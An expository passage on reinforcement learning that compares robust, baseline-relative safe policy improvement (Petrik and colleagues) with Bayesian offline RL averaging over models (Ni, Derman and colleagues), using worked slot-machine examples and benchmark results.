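The usual safety check compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, so even the baseline can fail when compared with itself. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, a new policy earns 1 more than the baseline at the first step, after which both face the same uncertain reward, between −10 and 10. The new policy is robust optimal and better by 1 in every model, but the check rejects it because its worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is 10. The optimistic-value test has the same weakness.

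The best policy may have to randomise, even when the set is rectangular by state-action pair. Suppose there are two models, and the baseline earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 in both. Each improves on the baseline in only one model, but choosing between them by coin toss gives an average improvement of 0.5 in both models.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, as is finding the smallest improvement that a given policy guarantees. The problem becomes easy if the baseline's transition probabilities are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then the same in every model and the problem is an ordinary robust MDP. Their approximate method treats these probabilities as known by setting the uncertainty of the baseline's actions to zero and leaving that of the others unchanged. The resulting policy departs from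 the baseline only where the data clearly support a change. The assumption is reasonable if the data come from running the baseline, but otherwise the method can lose the guarantee. Suppose the baseline is Risky, the estimate of p is 0.5 and the plausible range is 0.3 to 0.7. The method values Risky at 4.5 and switches to Safe, which earns 1.3 less than Risky if p is 0.7.

Petrik and colleagues tested the method on a grid representing a website's customers and on trading energy with a battery. With few samples, it improved on the baseline more than the other methods did in the first test, and it did best in most cases in the second. The nominal model's policy was sometimes much worse than the baseline.

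A drawback of this criterion is that the choice depends on the baseline. In the three-action process, the decision maker keeps Safe if Safe is the baseline and Risky if Risky is the baseline, because neither action is better than the other in every model.

### Averaging over the models

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, and most of its algorithms are deliberately pessimistic about actions that the data rarely or never contain. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) show that some of these algorithms in effect solve a robust MDP in which an unseen action may give the lowest possible reward forever. They propose instead training a policy that has memory and can learn during use to maximise the average return over a posterior distribution of models.

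A choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds illustrates the idea. The first machine pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the dataset contains only plays of this machine. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm always plays it. The Bayesian policy tries the second machine for a while and then settles on the one that seems better. In the paper's simulations, the Bayesian policy did slightly worse than the pessimistic one when the second machine was worse, and much better when it was better.

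To see the size of the effect, suppose the second machine pays 10% of the time under one plausible model and 90% under the other. A policy tries it ten times, then stays with it only if it has paid at least six times.

| Policy | Return if the second machine pays 10% | Return if it pays 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first machine | 50 | 50 |
| Try the second machine ten times | 46 | 90 |

The only robust optimal policy is never to try the second machine, because every try lowers the expected return in the first model. The policy that tries it is ε-robust optimal with ε of about 4, and it gains 40 in the good model. It is better on average if the probability of the good model is above about 9%, so the prior doesn't have to be precise here. Even a small tolerance ε allows useful experiments.

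Ni and colleagues also give a general bound on the Bayesian advantage, using two machines of this kind whose payout rates differ only slightly. The bound is positive only if the robust policy relies more on actions that the data barely cover than the Bayesian policy does. But in their example the robust policy never plays the poorly covered machine, so the bound guarantees no advantage there. The calculation in the table doesn't depend on the bound.

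For realistic tasks, their algorithm trains 100 models on the dataset, picks one at random for each simulated run and trains the policy on these runs. Without pessimism, such algorithms tend to overestimate the value of unfamiliar states. Long simulated runs reduce this problem, because an error in the estimated value at the end of a run of H steps counts only γ^H as much at the start. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. The algorithm ends a run once the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset, so it still avoids regions where the models have little data. A stricter limit shortened the runs and lowered the average score on the first benchmark below from 80.1 to 22.5.

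| Benchmark | Datasets | Average score of the Bayesian algorithm | Best pessimistic algorithm that learns a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The Bayesian algorithm was behind on all four averages, but it had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage of the possible actions, but only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage.

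Ni and colleagues also tested pessimism more directly by adding a penalty for uncertainty to their algorithm. On D4RL locomotion, a mild penalty left the score almost unchanged at 80.4, while the heaviest lowered it to 57.4. On NeoRL, every penalty they tried lowered the average. The effect varied widely between datasets, and on one of them a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because they had tuned the other settings for that version.

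These results are good evidence that pessimism isn't always necessary for a high average return, and that too much of it is harmful. They provide little evidence about worst-case guarantees, because each score measures the return in a single true environment. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in that environment, which is common in this field but impossible for someone who has only a fixed dataset.

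### Why the worst case is still useful

Unlike a Bayesian policy, an ε-robust optimal policy needs no prior, only the plausible set. It earns at least V_rob − ε in every model in that set, so it also earns at least that much on average under any prior over the set. A Bayesian policy's guarantee holds only on average over the models. Grand-Clément notes that, for a finite list of models, a policy's worst-case return equals its lowest average return over all priors.

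This is useful when people disagree about the probabilities. Someone who considers every p between 0.4 and 0.8 equally likely expects 5.4 from Risky, while someone who is almost sure that p is close to 0.4 expects only about 3.6. Both expect 5 from Safe. Data can eventually settle such disagreements, but until then the choice between Safe and Risky depends on a prior that has little evidence behind it.

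Learning during use also requires that mistakes be recoverable. Trying the second slot machine lowers earnings by about 4 in the bad model because the player can always go back to the first. If the second machine's first failure ended the game, the learning policy would earn about 0.1 in that model instead of 46, while the robust policy, which never plays that machine, would still earn 50. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back penalties for uncertainty where safety is critical.
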